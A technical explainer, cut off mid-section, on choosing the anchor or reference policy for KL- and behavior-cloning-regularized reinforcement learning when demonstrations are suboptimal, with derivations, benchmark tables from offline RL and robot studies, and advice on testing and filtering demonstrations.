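# Choosing the anchor policy when demonstrations or supervised models are suboptimal

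## What an anchor policy does and which ones are available

In reinforcement learning, an anchor policy is a policy that training keeps another policy close to. Training moves the learned policy toward whatever earns the most reward, or is estimated to earn the most, while an extra term in the training objective penalizes it for departing from the anchor. Robotics researchers use such terms to learn from logged data without running the robot, and language model developers use them when tuning chatbots on human ratings. Many papers call the anchor the reference policy or reference model.

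The anchor policy is usually trained on flawed data, such as demonstrations from clumsy robot operators or mediocre written answers for a chatbot. Keeping the new policy close to a bad anchor limits what it can learn from the reward, but loosening the constraint gives up whatever protection the anchor offered, so the choice of anchor matters a lot.

### Demonstrations, cloning and fine-tuning

A policy gives a probability to every available action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, and the action is either the next token (a word or part of one) or the complete response. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy's parameters to raise its reward, and the policy being adjusted is called the trained policy.

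Demonstrations are actions or written responses recorded from a person, a program or another model as examples to imitate. Behavior cloning (BC) trains a policy on them with ordinary supervised learning, raising the probability of each recorded action in the situation where it occurred. Cloning doesn't distinguish good examples from bad ones, so its results depend heavily on who or what collected the data, as Fujimoto and Gu (2021) point out in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

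Offline reinforcement learning uses recorded rewards as well as recorded actions. As Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define the setting in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the learner gets one fixed dataset and never interacts with the environment during training, whereas an online learner collects new data with its latest policy. The policy that produced the dataset is called the behavior policy. It is often unknown, and often a mixture of several policies. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it precisely as the distribution of actions in the dataset given the situation, so it exists even when five different operators drove the robot.

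Researchers commonly report offline results as D4RL scores, after a benchmark of simulated control tasks. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, compute the score as 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return), where the return is the total reward of an episode. If a random policy collects 200 and an expert 3,200, a policy that collects 1,700 scores 50. The names of the locomotion datasets describe the quality of their data:

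- "random" data comes from an untrained policy;
- "medium" data comes from a policy whose training stopped partway;
- "medium-replay" holds everything that policy met on its way to the medium level;
- "medium-expert" mixes expert and suboptimal data in equal amounts.

In language modeling, a base model is a model that has been pretrained to predict the next token of a very large amount of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behavior cloning on example responses, and it produces the SFT model. A reward model is a separate network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and gives any response a score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the SFT model to earn high scores. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the early recipe, which used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and about 100,000 prompts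 each for reward model training and reinforcement learning.

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for true quality. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Reasoning models often learn instead from rewards given by a program that checks whether an answer is correct, which are harder to overoptimize.

### Two ways to write the objective

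One form of the objective keeps the demonstrations in view throughout training. Fujimoto and Gu took TD3, an existing algorithm for continuous control, and added a single BC term:

maximize, on average over the pairs (s, a) in the dataset: λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here s is a situation, a is the recorded action, π(s) is the trained policy's action, and Q estimates the reward that will follow from that action. The squared term penalizes distance from the recorded action, and λ sets the weight of the estimated reward relative to this penalty. The change takes one line of code, and it matched the best offline methods at the time when the inputs were also rescaled.

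The other form replaces the demonstrations with a policy that can assign probabilities. Write π for the trained policy, π₀ for the anchor and r(y) for the reward of response y. The objective is then

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), with KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y) − log π₀(y)]

where both averages run over responses drawn from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives weight to responses that the anchor finds improbable. The coefficient β is the anchor strength, and a larger β holds the policy closer. To estimate the penalty, a training program samples a response from the trained policy, computes its log-probability under both models and takes the difference.

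*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, uses both forms. A per-token KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to the SFT model, and an additional loss on pretraining text moves it back toward the language of its original training data.

A BC term is also an anchor, even though no anchor model appears in the formula. Let b be the behavior policy. The BC loss is the average of −log π(y) over responses drawn from b, and it splits into two parts:

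BC loss = KL(b ‖ π) + entropy of b

Training cannot change the entropy of the behavior policy b, so lowering the BC loss lowers the divergence between b and the trained policy. Lambert does the same algebra for SFT in *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the textbook. The squared penalty in TD3+BC works similarly, except that a policy that picks a single action in each situation can at best match the average action recorded there.

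The KL term and the BC loss measure divergence in opposite directions. The KL term averages over the trained policy's outputs, so it heavily penalizes outputs that the anchor would almost never produce. The BC loss averages over the data, so it penalizes the policy for giving recorded responses low probability. It penalizes a new response only to the extent that the response takes probability away from the recorded ones.

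PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard RLHF algorithm, uses an "old policy" that is easy to mistake for an anchor. The old policy is a copy of the current policy, saved when PPO collects a batch of responses. PPO takes several gradient steps on that batch, clipping the ratio between new and old probabilities to a narrow band around 1 so that no single batch can move the policy far. It then updates the old policy to the latest version and collects a new batch. Lambert distinguishes this copy from the reference model, which stays frozen for the whole run. Over many batches, small PPO updates can move the policy any distance from its starting point, and a KL term with a fixed anchor penalizes that whole distance.

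### The policy that solves the objective

The KL-regularized objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra produce it. Define a candidate policy by multiplying the anchor's probability for each response by an exponential of its reward, then dividing by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives log π*(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Put this into the definition of KL(π ‖ π*), for any policy π, and multiply by β. After rearrangement the objective reads

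J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part does not depend on π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π and π* are the same, so π* is the unique optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the result from little more than the fact that a KL divergence cannot be negative, and traces it through statistical physics and control theory to language-model researchers, who largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the anchor as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Under this interpretation, choosing an anchor means choosing what to believe about good responses before seeing any reward.

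A comparison of two responses removes Z and leaves the log-odds rule:

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

The optimal log-odds equal the anchor's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards.

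Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and β is 0.5. The reward difference divided by β is 2, so the optimal policy multiplies the anchor's odds of the good response by e², about 7.4. If the anchor gives the good response probability 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19, the optimal policy raises that probability to 0.28, and the bad response is still more likely. If the anchor gives it probability 0.30, the optimal policy raises that to 0.76. The table also shows results for a smaller and a larger β.

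| Anchor's probability of the good response | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

The formula is a good guide to what an anchor does to a policy, but it describes the end point of training, and a real run may stop well short of it, particularly when β is small and the end point is far from the anchor. It also treats the response as a single choice, whereas many current systems apply the penalty separately at each token. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) shows that this is a different objective, because a penalty on the whole response penalizes each token for the divergence of every token after it, and a per-token penalty does not.

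### Three faults in an anchor

An anchor can fail because it rarely produces the good response. In this case, shown in the 0.05 row of the table, the reward can compensate. The good response becomes more likely than the bad one once the reward difference divided by β exceeds log 19, about 2.94. For a reward difference of 1, this requires a β below about 0.34. However, a smaller β loosens the anchor on every prompt, including those where it was useful.

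If the anchor gives the good response zero probability, no setting of β helps, because zero times any number is zero. A policy's support is the set of responses to which it gives non-zero probability, and the optimum always stays within the anchor's support. Even as β approaches zero, according to *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), the solution is only the best choice among the actions that the reference policy can take. A language model gives every response some probability, however small. If the good response has a probability of one in a million, the formula at β = 0.1 raises it to about 2 percent. But a run that starts from the anchor would draw that response about once in a million samples, and training can't reinforce it until then. In practice, such a response counts as outside the support.

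A BC term, by contrast, lets the policy put probability on responses that never appear in the demonstrations. In the two-response example, suppose the demonstrations contain only the bad response and the BC loss has the same weight of 0.5. The optimal policy then gives the good response probability 0.5, because the loss penalizes only the drop in the bad response's probability. This freedom is useful if the reward of an unrecorded action is known, but in offline reinforcement learning that reward has to be estimated, and the estimate is often poor.

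The remaining fault is that the anchor systematically favors a bad response. Demonstrators share a habit, such as padding their answers or taking a slow route around an obstacle, and the anchor reproduces it across prompts. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the consequence for robots and games: when the behavior policy is poor and good actions are improbable, the constraint can trap the learned policy in likely but low-quality actions.

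The log-odds rule gives the reward penalty needed to overcome such a habit. If the anchor prefers the bad response by 19 to 1 and β = 0.5, the optimum favors the good response only when the reward penalizes the habit by more than 0.5 × 2.94, or about 1.5 units. If the reward scores both responses alike, the optimum keeps the anchor's preference, whatever the value of β. This case is plausible in RLHF, since the people who write example answers and the people who rate responses may well share a taste for the same flaw.

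A two-response example can't distinguish an anchor that rarely produces the good response from one that favors a bad response, since a probability of 0.05 for the good response means 0.95 for the bad one. With many possible responses, if every alternative earns reward 0, the good response reaches a probability of 0.28 in either case, but the other 0.72 may be spread over a thousand different weak answers or concentrated on a single mistake. In the second case, the fix probably lies in the demonstrations.

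### Why keep a mediocre anchor at all

An anchor can be useful even if nobody would want to deploy it. Its most general use is to keep the trained policy where the value or reward estimates are reliable. In offline learning, value estimates are unreliable for actions missing from the dataset, a problem Fujimoto and Gu call extrapolation error. The policy drifts toward actions whose value it overestimates, and there is no new experience to correct the mistake. InstructGPT uses a KL term for a related reason, to limit overoptimization of the reward model. For this purpose, the best anchor is the one closest to the data behind the estimates, even if another policy performs better.

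Anchors also preserve skills and fluency. Korbak and colleagues show that pure reward maximization produces a policy that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect. Earlier work on translation, summarization and dialogue had found a milder form of this effect, in which text became less fluent and more repetitive. A KL term prevents the collapse because the optimal policy keeps some probability on every response in the anchor's support. For this purpose, the range of responses an anchor covers matters more than how polished they are, and a mediocre model may cover a wide range.

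Sometimes human-like behavior is itself the goal. A car that shares the road with human drivers should act in ways they can predict, and few reward functions measure predictability. An anchor for this purpose has to be based on human behavior, including that of unskilled people.

Offline experiments support the case for mediocre anchors, with a caveat about tuning. Wu and colleagues stopped training partway in four simulated walking and running tasks, added noise to the resulting policies, and collected a million steps from each noisy version. On most datasets, learners kept close to this poor data ended up much better than the partially trained policy behind it. However, Wu and colleagues tuned the strength of this constraint in the simulator, and Fu and colleagues warn that such tuning makes offline methods look better than they are, since a real deployment doesn't allow trial runs. Fu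 and colleagues also found that most methods did about as well on medium-expert data as on medium data, although half of the former came from an expert, so most methods gained little from good demonstrations mixed with weaker ones.

Some developers now train without an explicit anchor. Lambert reports that the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 contain no KL penalty. In work on an agent that operates a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero. An anchor is less necessary when a program can verify the reward. Even without the penalty, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to settle on solutions near the starting model. The case for an explicit anchor is strongest when the reward is a learned proxy or the data is fixed.

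### The candidates

- Raw demonstrations: a BC term on all the recorded data, which makes the behavior policy the anchor.
- Filtered or reweighted demonstrations: the same term on the better part of the data, or with more weight on better actions.
- The base model: the pretrained model before any example responses have shaped it, broad but unpolished.
- The SFT model: the usual choice in RLHF, where it is normally also the starting point of the trained policy.
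- Another model: a stronger or more specialized policy than the one in training, or several of them in combination.
- A moving anchor: a copy of the trained policy that training refreshes at intervals (a hard reset) or shifts a little at every step as an exponential moving average (a soft update, or EMA anchor), so that the optimum itself moves with repeated resets.

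## Using the raw demonstrations, and testing whether they are good enough

The simplest anchor is the whole set of demonstrations. A developer adds a BC term over every recorded example, good and bad, and relies on the reward to move the policy away from the bad ones. This needs no selection step or extra model, and the anchor covers exactly the data used to estimate values. However, all contributors influence the policy, even the worst ones.

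### The average of everyone who contributed

When several people contribute to a dataset, the behavior policy in each situation is a weighted average of their individual policies:

b(y) = w₁ · b₁(y) + w₂ · b₂(y) + …

Here b₁ is the first person's policy and w₁ is that person's share of the examples recorded in the situation. The weights depend on how much data each person contributes, regardless of skill, and unskilled people can easily contribute more. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* that less skilled robot operators recorded longer demonstrations. The BC loss averages over recorded steps, so if an expert and a novice each record 50 demonstrations and the novice takes twice as long, two thirds of the steps come from the novice. Written answers have the same problem when the loss averages over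 tokens, because the people who write the longest answers get the most weight.

Averaging does more damage to a policy that picks a single action in each situation. In TD3+BC, the average penalty in a situation splits into two parts:

average of (π − a)² = (π − ā)² + variance of the recorded actions

Training can't change the variance, so the BC term anchors the policy to ā, the mean recorded action. If half the operators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, ā points straight at the obstacle. The value estimate can move the policy away from ā. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives π = ā + (λ/2) · (slope of Q at π), so the size of the move depends on how steeply the estimated value changes at π. Halfway between two equally good routes, that slope may be close to zero, and then the value estimate barely moves the policy.

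Mandlekar and colleagues measured a version of this effect with plain cloning. Their default policy could represent several distinct actions in one situation. When they replaced it with a policy that outputs a single action, success rates on data from several operators fell, with a relative drop of 58 percent on a task with two robot arms.

### Which faults value estimates can correct

In offline learning, a value estimate can reliably steer the policy away from a recorded mistake only if the dataset also contains a better action in a similar situation.

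A noisy expert usually takes the right action and sometimes makes random mistakes. The right action is therefore common in the data, which also includes the mistakes, their poor results and the expert's recoveries. Together these provide ample information for estimating values. A mixture of good and bad demonstrators also contains the right action, though perhaps in only a tenth of the examples. Value estimates can still identify it if the rewards differ clearly and the policy can represent the good demonstrators' behavior separately from the others'.

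A consistently mediocre demonstrator is much harder to correct. If every annotator pads every answer, the data has no concise answers and so no record of the reward one would get. A reward model can score new responses, but this helps only if its scores are reliable for responses unlike those it was trained on.

Even mediocre data can contain the parts of a good policy. A robot that has never completed a route efficiently may have covered each part of it efficiently at some point, and a learner can in principle use value estimates to join those parts. Offline reinforcement learning researchers call this stitching.

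### A mediocre policy with added noise

For each of four simulated robots, Wu and colleagues built five datasets. One came from a mediocre, partially trained policy alone. In each of the other four, 40 percent of the steps came from that policy with added noise, 40 percent from the policy without noise, and 20 percent from purely random actions. The researchers cloned a policy from each dataset and then penalized divergence from the clone. The table averages the returns they report over the five datasets for each robot.

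| Simulated robot | Partially trained policy | Plain cloning | KL anchor to the clone | No anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,241 | 1,251 | 2,561 | below 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,206 | 3,908 | 6,169 | 5,883 |
| Hopper | 1,202 | 559 | 2,389 | 453 |
| Walker2d | 1,439 | 1,205 | 3,096 | 140 |

Cloning at best roughly matched the policy that collected the data. When the same clone was used as an anchor for a policy that also followed value estimates, the anchored policy earned about 1.5 to 2 times the returns of the policy that collected the data. Without any anchor, training failed on three of the four robots but came close to the anchored result on HalfCheetah, so how much an anchor helps varies a lot by task.

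Noise hurt cloning far more than it hurt the anchored policy. On Hopper, cloning scored 1,330 on the clean dataset and between 129 and 828 on the noisy ones, while the anchored policy stayed between 1,851 and 2,892 on all five. On Walker2d, the anchored policy did slightly better on every noisy dataset than on the clean one.

Wu and colleagues also tried four ways of measuring distance from the behavior policy, and none was consistently best. Methods that keep the policy within the support of the data, without matching the data's probabilities, showed no clear benefit either. They suspect that noise in these tasks mostly puts the robot in more varied situations and adds little variety to its actions in any one situation. If so, the result may not apply to language models, where a single prompt has a huge number of possible responses.

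### When noisy data beats expert data

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, give a theoretical account of when value estimates are worth the trouble. They measure the quality of a dataset with a number C*, the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a situation and action and how often the dataset contains them. If the data comes from the optimal policy, C* is 1. They assume that the total reward of an episode is at most 1, as in a task that the robot either completes or fails. Let H be the effective length of the task, S the number of possible situations and N the number of recorded steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the guaranteed limits on lost reward are:

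- cloning: (C* − 1) · H/2 + S · H/N
- conservative offline reinforcement learning: √(C* · S · H/N) + C* · S · H/N

The first term for cloning doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. With H = 100 and C* = 1.01, it permits a loss of 0.5, which is half the maximum reward. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning approach zero as data increases.

Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can do better than cloning in the worst case when the expert data is perfect. With near-perfect data, offline reinforcement learning can do better if only a few situations are critical, meaning that only a narrow set of actions will work in them. For example, a robot can reach for an object in many ways but has to be careful when grasping it. In the non-critical situations, rewards help the policy settle on a good enough action, while cloning trains it to copy whichever acceptable action the expert happened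 to choose.

Their main result compares how the limit on lost reward grows with task length H for cloning and for offline reinforcement learning. A cloned policy makes small errors, drifts into situations the expert never visited, and has no example of how to recover. A noisy expert's data includes such situations and the recoveries. If that data covers every step the optimal policy is likely to take, the limit grows with √H for offline reinforcement learning, compared with H for cloning. A task 100 times longer then raises the limit 10-fold for offline reinforcement learning and 100-fold for cloning.

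Kumar and colleagues tested this on simulated robot manipulation tasks with scripted demonstrators. They used Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. The noisy dataset included failed attempts and was the same size as the expert dataset. The table gives success rates.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
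|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

These large differences depend on careful tuning. Without it, CQL on expert data did no better than cloning on two of the three tasks. On demonstrations by human experts controlling a simulated hand, tuned CQL and cloning were about even. CQL scored 78 percent and cloning 71 percent on a hammering task, while CQL scored 79 percent and cloning 86 percent on opening a door.

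CQL also has no anchor policy in the sense used here. In a small grid-world experiment, Kumar and colleagues did test a method that constrains the policy to the data, and it too beat cloning when the data was imperfect. The study is therefore good evidence that a policy can exploit noisy data through value estimates, and weaker evidence that it could still do so with a BC term over the same data.

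### TD3+BC on data of different quality

TD3+BC is a direct test of the raw-data anchor, since its BC term covers every recorded action. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as the de facto standard baseline in the field, and the textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches it as a strong one. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report these D4RL scores for it:

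| Data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.0 | 8.5 | 1.6 |
| Medium | 48.3 | 59.3 | 83.7 |
| Medium-replay | 44.6 | 60.9 | 81.8 |
| Medium-expert | 90.7 | 98.0 | 110.1 |
| Expert | 96.7 | 107.8 | 110.2 |

The top and bottom rows are close to what Fujimoto and Gu originally measured. The middle rows are less certain. For example, Fujimoto and Gu reported 99.5 on Hopper's medium data, while Hu and colleagues report 59.3.

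On random data, TD3+BC did little better than plain cloning, which scored between 1 and 10. The anchor strength is part of the reason. Fujimoto and Gu set λ to 2.5 divided by the average size of the value estimates, which keeps the balance between reward and imitation steady across tasks but does not adjust for data quality. When they removed the BC term, performance collapsed except on some of the random datasets. Random data covers the possible actions broadly, so the BC term is less necessary for keeping the value estimates accurate, and it mostly holds the policy to poor behavior. Hu and colleagues found that their own variant of the method also needs a weaker constraint when the data is lower-quality and more diverse.

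TD3+BC fails differently on the maze tasks, where a simulated four-legged robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal. To find a full route, the policy usually has to join pieces of several recorded trajectories. TD3+BC scored 78.6 and 71.4 on the two datasets for the smallest maze, 3.0 and 10.6 on the medium maze, and 0.0 and 0.2 on the largest. The data contained the necessary pieces, since Diffusion-QL scored 49.0 and 61.7 on the same large-maze datasets. Diffusion-QL also uses a cloning loss, but its policy can represent several distinct actions in one situation. Much of TD3+BC's failure therefore probably comes from anchoring to an average action where recorded paths diverge, and less from staying close to the data.

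Cloning only the best trajectories is an obvious response to scores like these, and the next section takes it up.

### People of differing skill

Machine-generated datasets have regular flaws. For a more realistic test, Mandlekar and colleagues had six people remotely control simulated robot arms. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. The researchers then trained several algorithms on different subsets of the demonstrations. The table gives success rates for fitting a square nut onto a rod and for a diagnostic task with a drinks can. BC-RNN is behavioural cloning with a network that remembers recent observations. BCQ is an offline reinforcement learning method that considers only actions similar to recorded ones and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

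| Training data | Cloning | BC-RNN | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut: 100 demonstrations, experienced operators | 58.7% | 66.0% | 32.0% | 0.7% |
| Nut: 100 demonstrations, inexperienced operators | 22.0% | 39.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Nut: both sets together | 46.7% | 73.3% | 15.3% | 1.3% |
| Can: one success and one failure from each start | 64.0% | 70.0% | 44.7% | 6.0% |

Adding the inexperienced operators' data made plain cloning worse and BC-RNN better. So the same weak demonstrations can help or hurt, depending on whether the policy can tell different people's behavior apart. A plausible explanation is that the last few movements reveal what kind of operator produced them. Mandlekar and colleagues also stress that people don't act on the current view alone.

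The value-based methods did badly, even on a diagnostic task that should have been easy for them. One operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one placing the can in the bin and the other throwing it outside. BCQ and CQL both did worse than plain cloning, although half the data was plainly wrong and the rewards showed which half. The problem was specific to human data, because BCQ beat cloning by 91 to 65 percent on machine-generated data for a cube-lifting task.

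These results are hard to reconcile with those of Kumar and colleagues, who used the same CQL algorithm. They attribute poor results like these to a lack of offline tuning, and tuning did help in their experiments. But their biggest gains were on data from scripted demonstrators, and their gains on human data were small. A reasonable conclusion is that value estimates can be relied on to correct random noise, but that their ability to tell better demonstrations from worse ones in data from a group of people remained unproven as of 2022.

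The six-operator data is still a test bed: *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), an offline method for robot manipulation, uses 900 of its demonstrations across three tasks. Another recent line of work keeps all the raw data but changes how the value estimate enters. Pang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, label each recorded action 1 if its estimated value is at least the average for that situation, and 0 otherwise. They train the policy to imitate every action given its label, and when the policy runs they fix the label at 1. Suppose the probability of the label 1 were proportional to exp(Q/β). Bayes' rule then gives

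b(a | label 1) ∝ b(a) · exp(Q(a)/β)

which is the exact optimum for a KL term anchored to the behavior policy. The 0-or-1 label only approximates this. Even so, Pang and colleagues report results comparable to leading methods in simulated tasks with several cooperating agents, without the coefficient for anchor strength to which they say some earlier methods are highly sensitive. The approach still depends on the value estimates being right about which actions are above average.

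### Human-written answers as flawed targets

Many language models learn from demonstrations that people wrote. Those answers are often worse than the best answers the model can produce, partly for statistical reasons. If the quality of human answers and the quality of model samples follow the same bell curve, the best of eight samples will beat the average human answer by about 1.4 standard deviations. Even if the model's average were one standard deviation lower, its best of eight would still be ahead by about 0.4.

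Recognizing a good answer is also easier than writing one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used a dataset of Reddit posts in which the reference summaries are the short "TL;DR" lines that users added to their own posts. Those users weren't trying to write exemplary summaries. The people who compared summaries for the project went through paid training, got feedback on their choices, and stayed on only if they were fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers. The models trained on these comparisons produced summaries that people preferred to the human-written references. A strong BC term on the references would have kept the models close to text that they could surpass.

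Human text can still be better than typical model text. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on Wikipedia passages and scored its continuations by their average log-likelihood under the original model. The model's own text scored steadily lower as it got longer, because small errors accumulated, and fine-tuning barely helped. The scores of human text didn't fall. Human demonstrations can therefore be better than an average sample and worse than the best of many samples. An SFT model reproduces something like the average, and reinforcement learning moves the policy toward the best, so the demonstrations may be good training data early on and a poor anchor later.

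### Demonstrations as a target score

Rita and colleagues found another use for demonstrations, which is to calibrate the reward. For each prompt, a reward model scores both the demonstration and the trained policy's response, and the policy's reward is

−(score of the response − score of the demonstration)²

If the demonstration scores 2, a response that scores 2 gets the maximum reward of 0, one that scores 1.5 gets −0.25, and one that scores 5 gets −9. This removes the incentive to push the reward model's score ever higher, which is how overoptimization happens. The policy can also use entirely different words from the demonstration, which a BC term discourages.

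In one experiment, Rita and colleagues trained Llama 2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. With no KL term, the model reached nearly the highest possible reward, but a larger language model rated the text's naturalness close to zero. A carefully chosen β matched the distribution of rewards to that of human reviews, but small changes in β changed the model's behavior drastically. The calibrated reward matched the human distribution without a search for β. In the Wikipedia task, it kept the average log-likelihood within 1 percent of the human level and raised the naturalness score from 0.20 to 0.32. When Rita and colleagues combined a quality reward with a length penalty, the demonstrations also set the balance between the two, so they had no weight to tune.

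The formula treats the demonstrations as a ceiling, which is a drawback when they are flawed. A response that scores one point above the demonstration is penalized exactly as much as one that scores one point below it. The method suits cases where the reward model is reliable up to the level of the demonstrations and unreliable beyond it. It's a bad choice if the demonstrations are weak and the reward model is sound. Rita and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their summarization task because their demonstrations were 22,000 generated summaries that annotators had confidently preferred to an alternative.

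### Keeping imperfect humans as the anchor on purpose

In some settings the developer wants the policy to stay close to ordinary people, mistakes included. Diplomacy is a seven-player board game that nobody can win without cooperating with rivals. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. DORA, an agent trained without human data, became superhuman at a two-player version of the game. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) recounts that DORA played the full game poorly with any agents other than copies of itself, because it had learned conventions that nobody else followed.

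The remedy was to clone a policy from records of human games and add a KL penalty toward it while the agent searched for strong moves. The resulting agent was much stronger than the cloned policy and predicted human moves at least as accurately. This fits the log-odds rule, under which the agent departs from a common human move only when the gain outweighs people's preference for it.

A policy cloned only from the strongest players, though a better anchor in the usual sense, might predict average opponents less well. In such a case, it matters more that the demonstrations are typical of the people the policy will meet than that they are of high quality.

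### Sampling from the anchor

A developer can test whether an anchor is good enough before starting reinforcement learning. They sample n responses from the anchor to each of a few hundred representative prompts, and a trusted judge marks the good ones. For raw demonstrations, they sample from a model cloned from them. If each response has probability p of being good, the chance that at least one of n is good is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

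| Probability of a good response | 8 samples | 32 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 81% | over 99% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 28% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 3% | 23% |

With 200 prompts and 32 samples each, an anchor with p = 0.05 would produce at least one good response to about 160 of the prompts, and one with p = 0.001 to about 6. A single prompt with no good response is weak evidence against the anchor, since 32 failures can happen even when p is 0.09. The results should also be kept separate by prompt, because a good average can hide a group of prompts that the anchor never gets right.

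The judge has to be much more reliable than an ordinary reward model. If it wrongly approves 2 percent of bad responses, it has a 48 percent chance of approving at least one out of 32 bad responses, so a useless anchor would appear to succeed on almost half the prompts. A program that checks the answer is the best judge where one exists. Otherwise, a person should check the responses the automatic judge approved.

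If most prompts have several good responses among the 32, the demonstrations are good enough to anchor to. The reward only has to shift the odds between responses that the anchor already produces, so a moderate β is enough.

If many prompts yield at most one good response at first, but more after several hundred samples, the anchor can still be used, but only with a small β. At p = 0.001 and a reward difference of 1, the good response becomes more likely than the rest only if β is below 0.14. A β that small gives little protection against overoptimization, and training would rarely sample a good response to reinforce. Filtering the demonstrations or choosing another anchor is then likely to be better than lowering β.

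If hundreds of samples contain nothing good, a lower β won't help, and the developer needs new demonstrations or a different model. The same test is then worth running on the base model. If the base model succeeds where the cloned model fails, cloning the demonstrations has suppressed something useful. Some researchers claim that SFT does this to new reasoning strategies.

If the failures share one flaw, the developer should check that the training reward penalizes it. The developer can also include the original demonstration among the samples without telling the judge. If it usually ranks near the top, it contains something the model hasn't learned yet, and a BC term is worth keeping. If it usually ranks in the middle, the BC term would hold the policy to a level it already reaches without it.

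On long tasks, the developer should also start the anchor from points partway through and judge single steps, because full attempts can all fail even when the right choice is common at every step. Suppose a task takes ten decisions and the anchor gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts, so 32 full attempts will almost certainly all fail. If the steps are usually fine but the whole attempts fail, the anchor has the support it needs, and the developer needs a reward or value estimate for the individual steps. The mazes lack this too, since their only reward comes at the goal.

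## Filtering or reweighting the demonstrations first

If the raw demonstrations make a poor anchor, a developer can often build a better one from the same data by giving each recorded step a weight before cloning. The clone then maximizes

Σᵢ wᵢ · log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of the recorded action aᵢ in the situation sᵢ. With enough data, the clone gives each action a probability equal to its share of the total weight in that situation. A filter uses only the weights 0 and 1, while reweighting allows any positive number. The weighted clone can then serve as the anchor in a KL term. Alternatively, the developer can put the same weights into a BC term and skip the separate model.

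### What a filter is worth

Suppose 100 people answer the same prompt and 30 of their answers are good. A filter keeps 80 percent of the good answers and 20 percent of the bad ones. This leaves 24 good answers and 14 bad ones, so 63 percent are now good. The odds of a good answer rise from 0.43 to 1.71, a factor of 4, which is the ratio of the two pass rates. The anchor's log-odds of a good answer therefore rise by log 4, about 1.39.

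By the log-odds rule, the optimal policy keeps the whole gain from filtering. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.5, the good answers reach a probability of 0.93 with the filtered anchor, compared with 0.76 with the raw one. With the filtered anchor, the developer could instead raise β to about 1.6, more than three times as high, and still reach 0.76. The stronger anchoring matters if the reward is a proxy that the policy might overoptimize.

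A weak filter is hardly worth using. If 30 percent of the demonstrations are good, a filter that keeps 80 percent of the good ones and 60 percent of the bad ones raises the good share to 36 percent and discards a third of the data. A developer can estimate both pass rates by judging a random hundred demonstrations by hand, including ones that the filter rejected. If the data contains no good answer to a prompt, filtering can't help with that prompt.

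### Keeping the top trajectories

Where the return of each trajectory is known, the simplest filter keeps the best few percent:

wᵢ = 1 if the return of the trajectory is in the top x percent, and 0 otherwise

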